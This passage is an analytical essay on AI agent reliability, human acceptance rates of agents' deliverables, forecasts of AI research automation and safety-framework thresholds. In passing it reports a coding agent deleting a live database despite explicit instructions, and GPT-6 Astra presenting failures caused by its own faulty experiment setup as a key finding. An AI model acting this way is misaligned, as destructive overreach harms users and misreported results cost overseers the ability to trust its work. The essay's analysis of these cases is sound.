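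A more basic objection is that reliability in this sense stops mattering once accuracy is high enough. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, put that point at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for unsupervised, high-stakes work, and doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. At 99.9%, an agent would have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 independent tasks without a failure, compared with 99% at 99.999%. They reject a straight-line extrapolation of their results, which would reach perfect reliability in about three years, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

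### Tests, tools and recovery

The step-accuracy formula assumes that an agent never recovers from a mistake. A coding agent often does by running tests, as in the Bun port. Suppose step accuracy is 99%, a test catches 90% of wrong steps, and the agent gets one more attempt at each step that fails the test. The effective step accuracy is then

0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.9989,

and the length at 50% success rises from 69 steps to about 636. A fairly good test is therefore worth almost as much as a tenfold cut in the agent's own error rate. The value of tests does not contradict the finding that instructions to self-check helped only partly, because a test gives the agent new information, while a model that rereads its own answer may repeat the same mistake.

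Tools can also remove steps. A short program can look up and add thousands of numbers without an error, so an agent allowed to write code could easily do Sinha and colleagues' task. They chose the task to measure what the model can do by itself, and they acknowledge that good results on it are necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. Real work also requires the agent to make the plan, and many of the failures in HORIZON arose in planning.

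Some actions cannot be undone. Rabanser and colleagues recall that in July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Any test of an irreversible step has to come before the step itself, and without a test the agent has to get the step right the first time. The original formula then applies, but only to the irreversible steps. If a job of 1,000 steps has five irreversible ones, and the agent gets each right 99% of the time, its chance of getting all five right is 95%, however often it has to repeat the other 995.

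## Whole jobs judged by clients and experts

Tests help a coding agent catch its own mistakes, but a program can pass every test and still be unfit to use. In most jobs, a client, a manager or an expert decides whether the work is good enough to use. The *acceptance rate* is the share of complete deliverables that this person accepts. It is usually much lower than you would expect from test scores or time horizons.

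### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems from 12 open-source projects, scores AI-written fixes by running tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. They reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models, covering 95 of the problems, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

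The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. They approved only 68% of these, so some rejections reflect the reviewer's taste rather than the code. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Their approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, or 35 points below it without the adjustment. Of the 475 attempts, 265 (56%) passed the tests, so the unadjusted gap means the maintainers would have merged only about 21% as they stood.

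Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the reported problem, or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers approved hardly more fixes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of Opus 4's failures were due to code quality alone. GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code by this standard than the Anthropic models. The jobs were small, with the human fix changing about 17 lines on average, and METR had asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

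The maintainers also rated how close each fix was to being mergeable. Based on METR's averages, about 32% of all attempts passed the tests and were at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. If that includes every fix the maintainers approved, about a third of the rejected fixes that had passed the tests needed only finishing touches.

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of mergeable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their changes after review, and better prompting might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR also found that approval was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

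Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests from a pull request (a proposed change to a project) check for one particular solution and may reject others that work. METR looked for this by having maintainers review fixes for 27 problems where the AI had failed the tests. They found a valid fix for only one of the 27, so the tests' errors in this sample mostly favoured the AI.

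### Freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on whole commissioned projects, including architectural plans, product designs, games and data analyses. They bought most of the 240 projects from experienced freelancers on Upwork. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The projects took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours (mean 28.9) and cost a median of $200 (mean $633).

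Trained evaluators and subject experts compare the AI's files with the professional's. They accept the AI's version if it satisfies the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a deliverable could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards.

Evaluators reportedly agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they would pick out the same successes. Almost all the work was bad, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

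When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an acceptance rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%, GPT-5.5 6.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 8.3%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. With 240 projects, Fable 5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 21%, but that whole range is well above 2.5%, so chance doesn't explain the rise since release.

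Some of the improvement may come from a better test setup. The three newest models had over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved one or the budget ran out. The budget for Fable 5 was $150 per project. If every run had cost that much, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the professionals charged on average. The actual cost is lower because the Center for AI Safety set the cap so that not too many runs would reach it.

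Some of the rejected deliverables in the published examples look almost finished. One job was to make a new version of a client's engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but up close the prongs that hold the stone were crude and rounded. Another job was to produce a floor plan and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking image that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no textures. None of Fable 5's three published examples was good enough to accept.

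The Center for AI Safety still pays people to judge the work, partly because a reviewer has to open the 3D file to discover that the bathroom image is fake. It built an AI judge and calibrated it on four earlier models, and the judge reproduced their combined acceptance rate. But the judge was far too lenient on newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice as many as the human evaluators did. It still ranked the models almost correctly, so it can track relative progress, but a firm that relied on it to decide what to send to clients would deliver a lot of bad work.

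### Professional tasks with a scoring program

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, tried to combine professional standards with automatic scoring. More than 250 experts helped build 1,490 tasks from 55 fields, many based on past projects that had taken them days or weeks. A program compares the agent's output with the expert's reference or checks it against a rubric. Experts set the standard, but nobody reviews the finished product to decide whether to use it.

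The test can include only work with a checkable target. Sun and colleagues would accept a task to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the maps and characters with those in the original, but they would turn down a task to design a role-playing game with monsters.

Still, the tasks are hard. In June 2026, the strongest agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, scored below 50% on the easiest tier and under 10% on the hardest. On average, mainstream agents fully passed less than 1% of the hardest tasks. GPT-6 Astra has since fully completed 52.2% of the near-term tasks, so almost half of its deliverables for those tasks still had at least one fault.

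### Epoch AI's own work

In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its work to test whether they could do its staff's jobs. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees, although two of the models were at the top of its capabilities index.

An October round with slightly older models ended the same way. In that round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new hire, and one attempt at each task without human help.

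In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected every deliverable or sent it back for revision. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the score as 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier criteria first.

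Some errors take much more work to find and fix than others. Fable 5.1 made a graphic so crowded that readers would have struggled to see its point. A designer could spot the problem at a glance and fix it by removing things. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer would have to look into the setup to notice the mistake, then rerun the experiment.

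With only 11 tasks, an agent could score zero even if its true success rate were fairly high. One that did acceptable work 24% of the time would fail all 11 in about one test out of 20. Epoch had also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch removes each task once a model can do it, models will keep scoring zero no matter how much of the work they take over.

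### Unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. They asked researchers who had written the original papers to grade the results as they would a conference submission. One question concerned the personas of language models, and the other how a model for tabular data can detect that its data have changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and separate credit for experiments.

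The agents did all the engineering. They debugged their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

Both authors rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent tried a few signals inside the model, found they did not work, and concluded that no useful signal existed.

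The agents began with ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small datasets and gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Each spent less than half of its budget for running costs. Both also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection without review.

AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws during the work. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether that reviewer could recognise a good one.

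Repairing such a paper would mean redesigning the study. The authors could have kept only the literature search, the code and a few minor findings that interested them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, the model failed in nearly all the same ways. But two questions are a small sample. The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach.

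METR tested judgment on smaller pieces of research work. In the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored these and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models of a year earlier. An evaluation can apparently clear that bar without being useful to METR's staff. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check.

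### Why acceptance falls so far below time horizons

| Work | Who decides | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fixes, METR | Project maintainers | Fit to merge | About half of test-passing fixes, after adjustment |
| Freelance projects, Center for AI Safety | Trained evaluators and experts | A reasonable client would accept it | 15.8% |
| Professional tasks, Sun and colleagues | A program, with experts' references | Every check passed | 52.2% of near-term tasks |
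| Epoch AI's own work, Hong | Epoch AI | Standard for employees | No model met it |
| Research papers, Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of the original papers | Acceptance at a top conference | 0 of 2 |
| Designing evaluations, Kinniment and colleagues | METR's researchers | Useful to METR | None |

METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and newer models have reached about a working week. The median project in the Remote Labor Index took 11.5 hours. If the horizon applied there, Opus 4.6 would have completed about half of the projects, but evaluators accepted 4.2% of them.

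GPT-5.5 did at least as well as the expert in 84.9% of comparisons on OpenAI's *GDPval*, but its acceptance rate on the Remote Labor Index was 6.3%. People judged the work in both, so human judging alone does not explain the gap. Mazeika and colleagues describe *GDPval* as covering work that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are more specialised and result in a wider variety of products.

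One likely cause is the number of requirements in a whole job. Suppose a client rejects a project if any of 20 independent requirements is missing. An agent that meets each requirement 83.2% of the time would complete 2.5% of projects, and one that meets each 91.2% of the time would complete about 16%. The entire rise in the index since its release could therefore come from a fairly small improvement in how reliably agents meet each requirement. An agent that meets each one 98% of the time would complete two-thirds of projects.

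The index offers some evidence against this explanation. The Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall, and if anything rose slightly, as human time increased, even though longer projects should have more requirements and therefore fail more often. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they cannot do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. The kind of work seems to matter more than its length, so the Center for AI Safety does not convert its results into a time horizon.

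Unstated context is another cause. METR's time-horizon tasks come with complete instructions, while the maintainers judged code by conventions that the problem report did not mention, and Epoch's designers expected the models to infer a house style from examples. The freelance briefs contain enough information to do the project, but a jeweller would not think to write that the prongs should look professional. A client who saw the draft could add that in one sentence, but the agents never got such a reply because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to anyone.

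The lack of an automatic check probably matters most. An agent with a good test can keep trying until its work passes. In the large software rewrites, for example, engineers could compare the new program with the old one. Without such a test, an agent has to judge its own work, and the Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic when they do. Adding a second agent as a critic improved the freelance projects, but critics were not enough to fix the research papers.

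METR's *June 2026 progress report* describes the same divide inside AI companies. When progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they are much weaker at strategic judgment. Kirgis and colleagues point to cases in which agents outperformed human experts on AI research tasks with a fixed score to improve, such as training a small language model faster. Their own experiment was also in AI research, so a lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to be the main problem.

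### What a low acceptance rate leaves out

A rejected draft can still save hours. Suppose a professional spends one hour on instructions and review for an 11.5-hour project, and 15.8% of the drafts are acceptable. If the rest are worthless, AI saves only 7% of the professional's time. If repairing a rejected draft takes half as long as doing the project by hand, AI saves 49%. The acceptance rate is the same in both cases, so calculating the time saved also requires timing the repairs.

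According to a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article, 45.6% of the failures in the Remote Labor Index came from work below professional standard and 35.7% from incomplete or malformed deliverables. These figures correspond to the 2025 acceptance rate of 2.5%. A professional may be able to supply a missing file quickly, but a poor design may take longer to repair than to replace.

Professionals do not always get their work accepted either. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written fixes that their projects had previously merged. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which the AI conference NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

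In the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, the professional's work is the standard, so it counts as a success by definition. Nobody has measured how often a second freelancer would match the first. If a second freelancer did so 70% of the time, an adjustment like METR's would raise Fable 5's score from 15.8% to about 23%. The adjusted score would still be low, but it would be a fairer comparison with the person a client might otherwise hire.

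AI-written papers have also passed peer review. According to Kirgis and colleagues, one of three papers by the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop, and a developer reported that the main proceedings of a leading language conference had accepted a paper by another system, Zochi. People helped prepare the Zochi paper. Kirgis and colleagues give such successes little weight because papers are cheap to generate and a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances.

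The choice of work also affects the results. The Remote Labor Index has many projects in design, 3D modelling, video and audio, where an agent must operate graphical software and judge how the result looks or sounds. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end programming because evaluators could not easily judge it on their web platform, although AI is good at coding. They argue that their mix is much closer to the real freelance market than that of earlier tests, which concentrated on software, research and writing. An accounting firm or a software company buys a different mix, however, so 15.8% is probably too low an estimate for much of its work. But visual work cannot explain every low rate, because the maintainers were judging short pieces of code.

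## Forecasting when work will be handed over

Acceptance rates and time horizons describe what agents can do now. To predict when people will hand over a kind of work, a forecaster also needs a rate of improvement and a required success rate. Forecasters argue mostly about the rate of improvement, but the required success rate can change the predicted date by years.

### From 50% to 99%

If the working week that METR reported in November is a 50% horizon, the best models complete about half of the tasks that take a person 40 hours. Suppose this horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months and the success curve keeps its shape, so that the horizons at all other success rates double at the same pace. Models then reach 99% on these tasks when the 99% horizon has grown to 40 hours. The wait in months is

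3.6 × log₂(h₅₀ / h₉₉),

where h₅₀ and h₉₉ are today's horizons at 50% and 99%.

Under a constant hazard, h₅₀ is 69 times as long as h₉₉, so models that now complete a task half the time would need 6.1 doublings of their horizon, or 22 months, to complete it 99% of the time. The logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 requires 7.7 doublings, or 28 months, and the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 requires 10.2, or 37 months. Counting from December 2026, models would reach 99% in October 2028, April 2029 or January 2030, respectively. The length of the task doesn't affect the wait, which depends only on the ratio of the two horizons.

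| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic, slope 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| 90% | 10 months | 13 months | 16 months |
| 99% | 22 months | 28 months | 37 months |
| 99.9% | 34 months | 41 months | 57 months |

Someone who reviews the output has no reason to wait, because a model that succeeds half the time already saves 40% of the working time if instructions and review take 10%. Two forecasters who agree about the models and the trend could therefore disagree about whether people can delegate week-long tasks now or must wait until 2028 to 2030. Models would reach the 99.8% success rate needed to skip review in the earlier example between mid-2029 and early 2031.

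### What could change the wait

A steeper success curve would shorten the time to 99% reliability. If the logistic slope rose from 0.6 to 1 along the way, models would need less than 17 months. The slope could also fall. The published horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.41, which would mean 40 months. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noted that after o3 the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to its older, slower trend while the 50% horizon kept accelerating. Some suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% estimates.

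Automatic checks and retries raise reliability without any change to the model. Suppose a test catches 90% of faulty results and the agent then gets one fresh attempt. The agent reaches 99% overall once 93.6% of its first attempts succeed, which cuts the wait to between 12 and 20 months, depending on the curve. This assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If no retry can fix half of the failures, the agent needs to succeed on 98.2% of its first attempts, and the test brings the date forward by only three to five months.

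If the doubling time returned to its earlier value of seven months, the wait would lengthen to between 43 and 71 months. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to that pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and could not sustain that growth once it made up a large part of their spending. METR's November results show no such slowdown yet.

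The pace also differs between fields. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated in February 2026 that the 80% horizon on its cybersecurity tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, the success rate on a cybersecurity task that models now complete 80% of the time would reach 99% in 21 to 35 months.

Two other obstacles could matter more than the trend. If more than 1% of requests are impossible, models will never reach 99% on the whole mix. The corrected comparison with OpenAI's internal work also suggested that horizons for ordinary office work are 20 to 35 times shorter than METR's. If so, models would reach 99% on an ordinary task of the same length another 16 to 18 months later.

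### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In a January 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and about 40 hours. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised this slightly in case the recent faster growth continued.

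Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours the next month. By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too low and expected a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once, but only four reliably.

The November figure of about 40 hours is at roughly the 80th percentile of the January forecast. It is less than half the March figure, but METR changed its tasks in between, and the choice of tasks alone can change a horizon by a factor of two. The March forecast may therefore prove too high, but the evidence doesn't rule it out.

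A year earlier, Cotra had made the opposite mistake. The forecasts for 2025 overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached about $30.5 billion rather than the predicted $17 billion or so. A low starting figure may explain part of the revenue error. Still, customers were paying much more for AI than its benchmark scores had led Cotra to expect, which might happen if they found systems useful even when those systems often failed.

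In the March post, Cotra also questions whether long horizons are needed at all. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging task, because each action depends on the last, but they can divide a month-long software project, and they almost always divide work that takes years. If agents could consistently complete 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and assign parts of a much larger project to others. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months, but thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of software.

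The argument depends on the word "consistently". A 2,000-hour project divides into 25 pieces of 80 hours. If agents complete each piece 80% of the time and nobody checks the pieces, the whole project succeeds 0.4% of the time. At 99% per piece, it succeeds 78% of the time. Dividing the work shortens the tasks an agent must handle, but it doesn't remove the need for high reliability or checks between the pieces.

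### The AI Futures Project's models

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The group's main milestone is the Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The definition only compares AI without engineers to engineers without AI, so a company can meet it and still need its engineers. Suppose a company's engineers produce one unit of software a day by themselves and 20 with AI, while AI alone produces two. The company has an Automated Coder, since two is more than one, but it would lose 90% of its output if it fired the engineers. Cotra's January forecast used a stricter test for near-full automation of AI research, which is that the leading company could fire all its technical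 staff and slow down by less than 25%. Cotra gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2026. METR found in October that AI still needed people for the most important parts of model training, which suggests that it won't happen by then, the more likely outcome under Cotra's forecast.

The group's original method for forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive converts time horizons into research speed. The forecasters choose an 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need, then use the trend to estimate how much *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an AI model would need to reach it. As effective compute approaches this level, AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks, and the forecasting model adds the agents' work to the engineers' work. This coding labour and the computing power for experiments determine how quickly algorithms improve, and better algorithms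 raise effective compute. After the Automated Coder arrives, the forecast depends heavily on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that change brings the date forward by less than six months. Requiring 99% success on one-year tasks instead of 80% would push the date back by 16 to 27 months.

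The earlier estimate puts GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon at four to seven hours. If that is right, the one-year requirement (2,000 working hours) is eight or nine doublings away and would be met in about mid-2029. A model that met it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 11 to 90 hours, depending on which of the three success curves holds. A company could therefore prefer such a model to its whole engineering staff and still need people to check month-long projects.

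The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because it assumed smaller speedups before that point. Three months later, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had originally assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo cut to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. METR's November trend is faster still, at 3.6 months.

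By mid-2026, the AI Futures Project gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, rather than to time horizons. It was unclear how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagreed about whether horizons would grow faster than exponentially.

In its simplest version, the new method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is now U, an Automated Coder needs U*, and U − 1 doubles every D months, the wait is

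D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These give a wait of 21 months, until roughly spring 2028. The required uplift is less uncertain than the required horizon, but the present uplift is very uncertain. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for it is 1.04, the factor METR found among the new developers in its late-2025 trial. Starting from that figure would lengthen the wait to 44 months.

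The doubling time rests partly on surveys of Anthropic staff, whose estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The group argues that the doubling time stays roughly the same if staff overestimate uplift by a steady amount. That holds if they exaggerate the gain above 1 by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate the whole speedup by a constant factor. Correcting for a proportional error as large as the one in METR's first trial would reduce the two survey figures to 0.84 and 2.7. Uplift would still have risen a great deal, but uplift minus one would have started below zero, so it would have no doubling time.

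The group also extrapolated AI company revenue, and found that horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the parameters for all three and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Switching to uplift also replaces one weak measurement with another, since METR had doubts about both its task suite and its trials of developers' speed.

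In mid-2026, the group estimated that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, earlier than most of the group's other estimates. Another of the group's forecasters, wary of errors in the model, gave the Automated Coder only a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. All the group's current forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

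### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Kwa built a simpler version with eight for METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kwa's version leaves out time horizons because one assumption about their growth could move the larger model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Its central quantity is f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the rest, so the same staff can put 1/(1 − f) times as much labour into each remaining task. This speedup factor is 2 when f is 50% and 100 when f is 99%.

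With S for the efficiency of AI software, L for the number of researchers and C for computing power, the model is

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β).

The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and computing power contribute, and β determines how quickly further improvements become harder to find. The share f follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute, C × S, and approaches 100% without ever reaching it.

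Raising f from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. At the midpoint of Kwa's range for this parameter, raising it from 50% to 99% takes about 490,000 times as much. At Kwa's starting rates, software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year and reaches that level in about five years. The full model lets these rates change and gives a median date in 2032. Kwa puts little weight on the exact year because the work took about 15 hours, but expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone slows it down.

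The starting value looks low. Kwa put f between 25% and 50% in January 2026. By the same formula, Kwa's later estimate that AI had multiplied Anthropic researchers' output by 2.5 implies 60%, which the model's middle values would not reach until early 2027. Cotra's guess of around ten implies 90%, which the model would reach around the start of 2029. The two estimates are far apart, so measuring speedups instead of horizons has not removed the uncertainty.

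*METR Time Horizons* predicted that AI would double the speed of companies' research once models could do tasks that take people about six months. METR found roughly that speedup at Anthropic in October 2026, when models could only do tasks about 25 times shorter. Even if AI caused only part of the speedup, it was saving a lot of time at a much lower level of reliability than predicted.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

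AI companies need a way to recognise when AI is taking over their research, because their safety frameworks require stronger protections at that point. The three main frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company and level | Threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one | Acceleration |
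| OpenAI, High | The effect of giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Acceleration, expressed as added workers |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Replacement or acceleration |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Acceleration |
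| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Replacement |

From March 2025, Anthropic had a threshold of each kind, one for fully automating entry-level AI research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, it rewrote the policy around a doubling of progress. In April, it clarified that this meant the pace of improvement in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Productivity would double much sooner, because computing power also limits the pace of improvement.

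Anthropic judged in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace, but METR's October estimate of about twice the earlier pace is at or near that threshold. If only AI's contribution counts, METR's figures give a factor of about 1.7. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap, whatever its competitors do.

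OpenAI's High level requires stronger security, and its Critical level requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra below its indicative threshold for High on the research debugging test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model scored 78%, equivalent to 32 out of 41, on finding and fixing real bugs from the company's experiments. The bugs had originally taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix.

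This test is a poor measure of the High threshold, which OpenAI defined by how much an assistant helps a researcher. The test measures how often the model succeeds alone. If giving instructions and confirming a fix take 10% of the time needed to find the bug by hand, a model that succeeds 78% of the time saves 68% of that time on average. Such a model could be as useful as a good assistant and still fall short on the test. A model could also do well on the test without being that useful, because debugging is only part of a research engineer's work.

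Google DeepMind separates the two measures most clearly. It recommends level 3 on a security scale developed by the research organisation RAND for models at the acceleration level, and the stricter level 4 for those at the automation level. It reasons that acceleration comes from models combined with a company's workflows, so someone who stole only the model would gain less, whereas a model that can do all the research would let anyone with enough computing power build far more capable systems. Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant acceleration, and people were still involved in most code changes, so the model had probably reached neither the acceleration nor the automation level.

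### Speed or replacement

The case for watching time savings is that acceleration can become dangerous while people still take part in the work. OpenAI says it is concerned that, at its Critical level, new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than its oversight can identify and handle them. A new model generation every four weeks would cause that problem even if engineers still corrected the agents ten times a day, so a framework triggered only by full automation would respond too late. Anthropic's roughly doubled pace is already a step toward that speed.

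The case for watching reliability is that review limits how far this can go. Kwa's factor of 1/(1 − f) counts no human time on the tasks AI does. If people spend 10% of the original time on each of those tasks for instructions and review, the factor becomes

1/((1 − f) + 0.1f).

Review lowers the factor only from 2 to 1.8 at f = 50%, but from 100 to 9 at f = 99%. By the research formula Kwa cites, OpenAI's fivefold acceleration would require researchers to be about 19 times as productive if computing power stayed the same. To get there, a company would have to cut review well below 10%, which it could do safely only with much more reliable agents or good automatic checks. The same limit applies to jobs, because a firm that reviews every result must still employ people who can do so.

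The size of the expected change determines which measure is more useful. Time savings are enough to predict a doubling of research speed, but a tenfold increase in researchers' output is hard to forecast without knowing how much of the AI's work people can leave unchecked.

A weakness in the case for reliability, though, is its assumption that people will stop checking only when the work is good enough. Huang and colleagues showed why a worker who bears few of the consequences of an error may stop much sooner, and a company racing a competitor may have a similar incentive. Reliability can indicate when it becomes sensible to delegate work without supervision, but people may hand it over before then.

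### Different dates for different tasks

The success rate an AI needs before people can delegate work to it depends on the task. One commenter on *METR Time Horizons* argued that the required rate rises when success is hard to verify, when failure has serious consequences, or when the attempt is expensive, as when an AI moves a large ship. Software is usually easy to test and, with backups, easy to restore, whereas military operations are hard to test and hard to undo.

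The table applies different requirements to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of 3.6 months. The times count from December 2026.

| Human time for the task | 50% success | 90% success | 99% success | 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Already | Already | 8 months | 22 months |
| 8 hours | Already | 5 months | 19 months | 33 months |
| 40 hours | Now | 13 months | 28 months | 41 months |
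| 400 hours | 12 months | 25 months | 40 months | 53 months |

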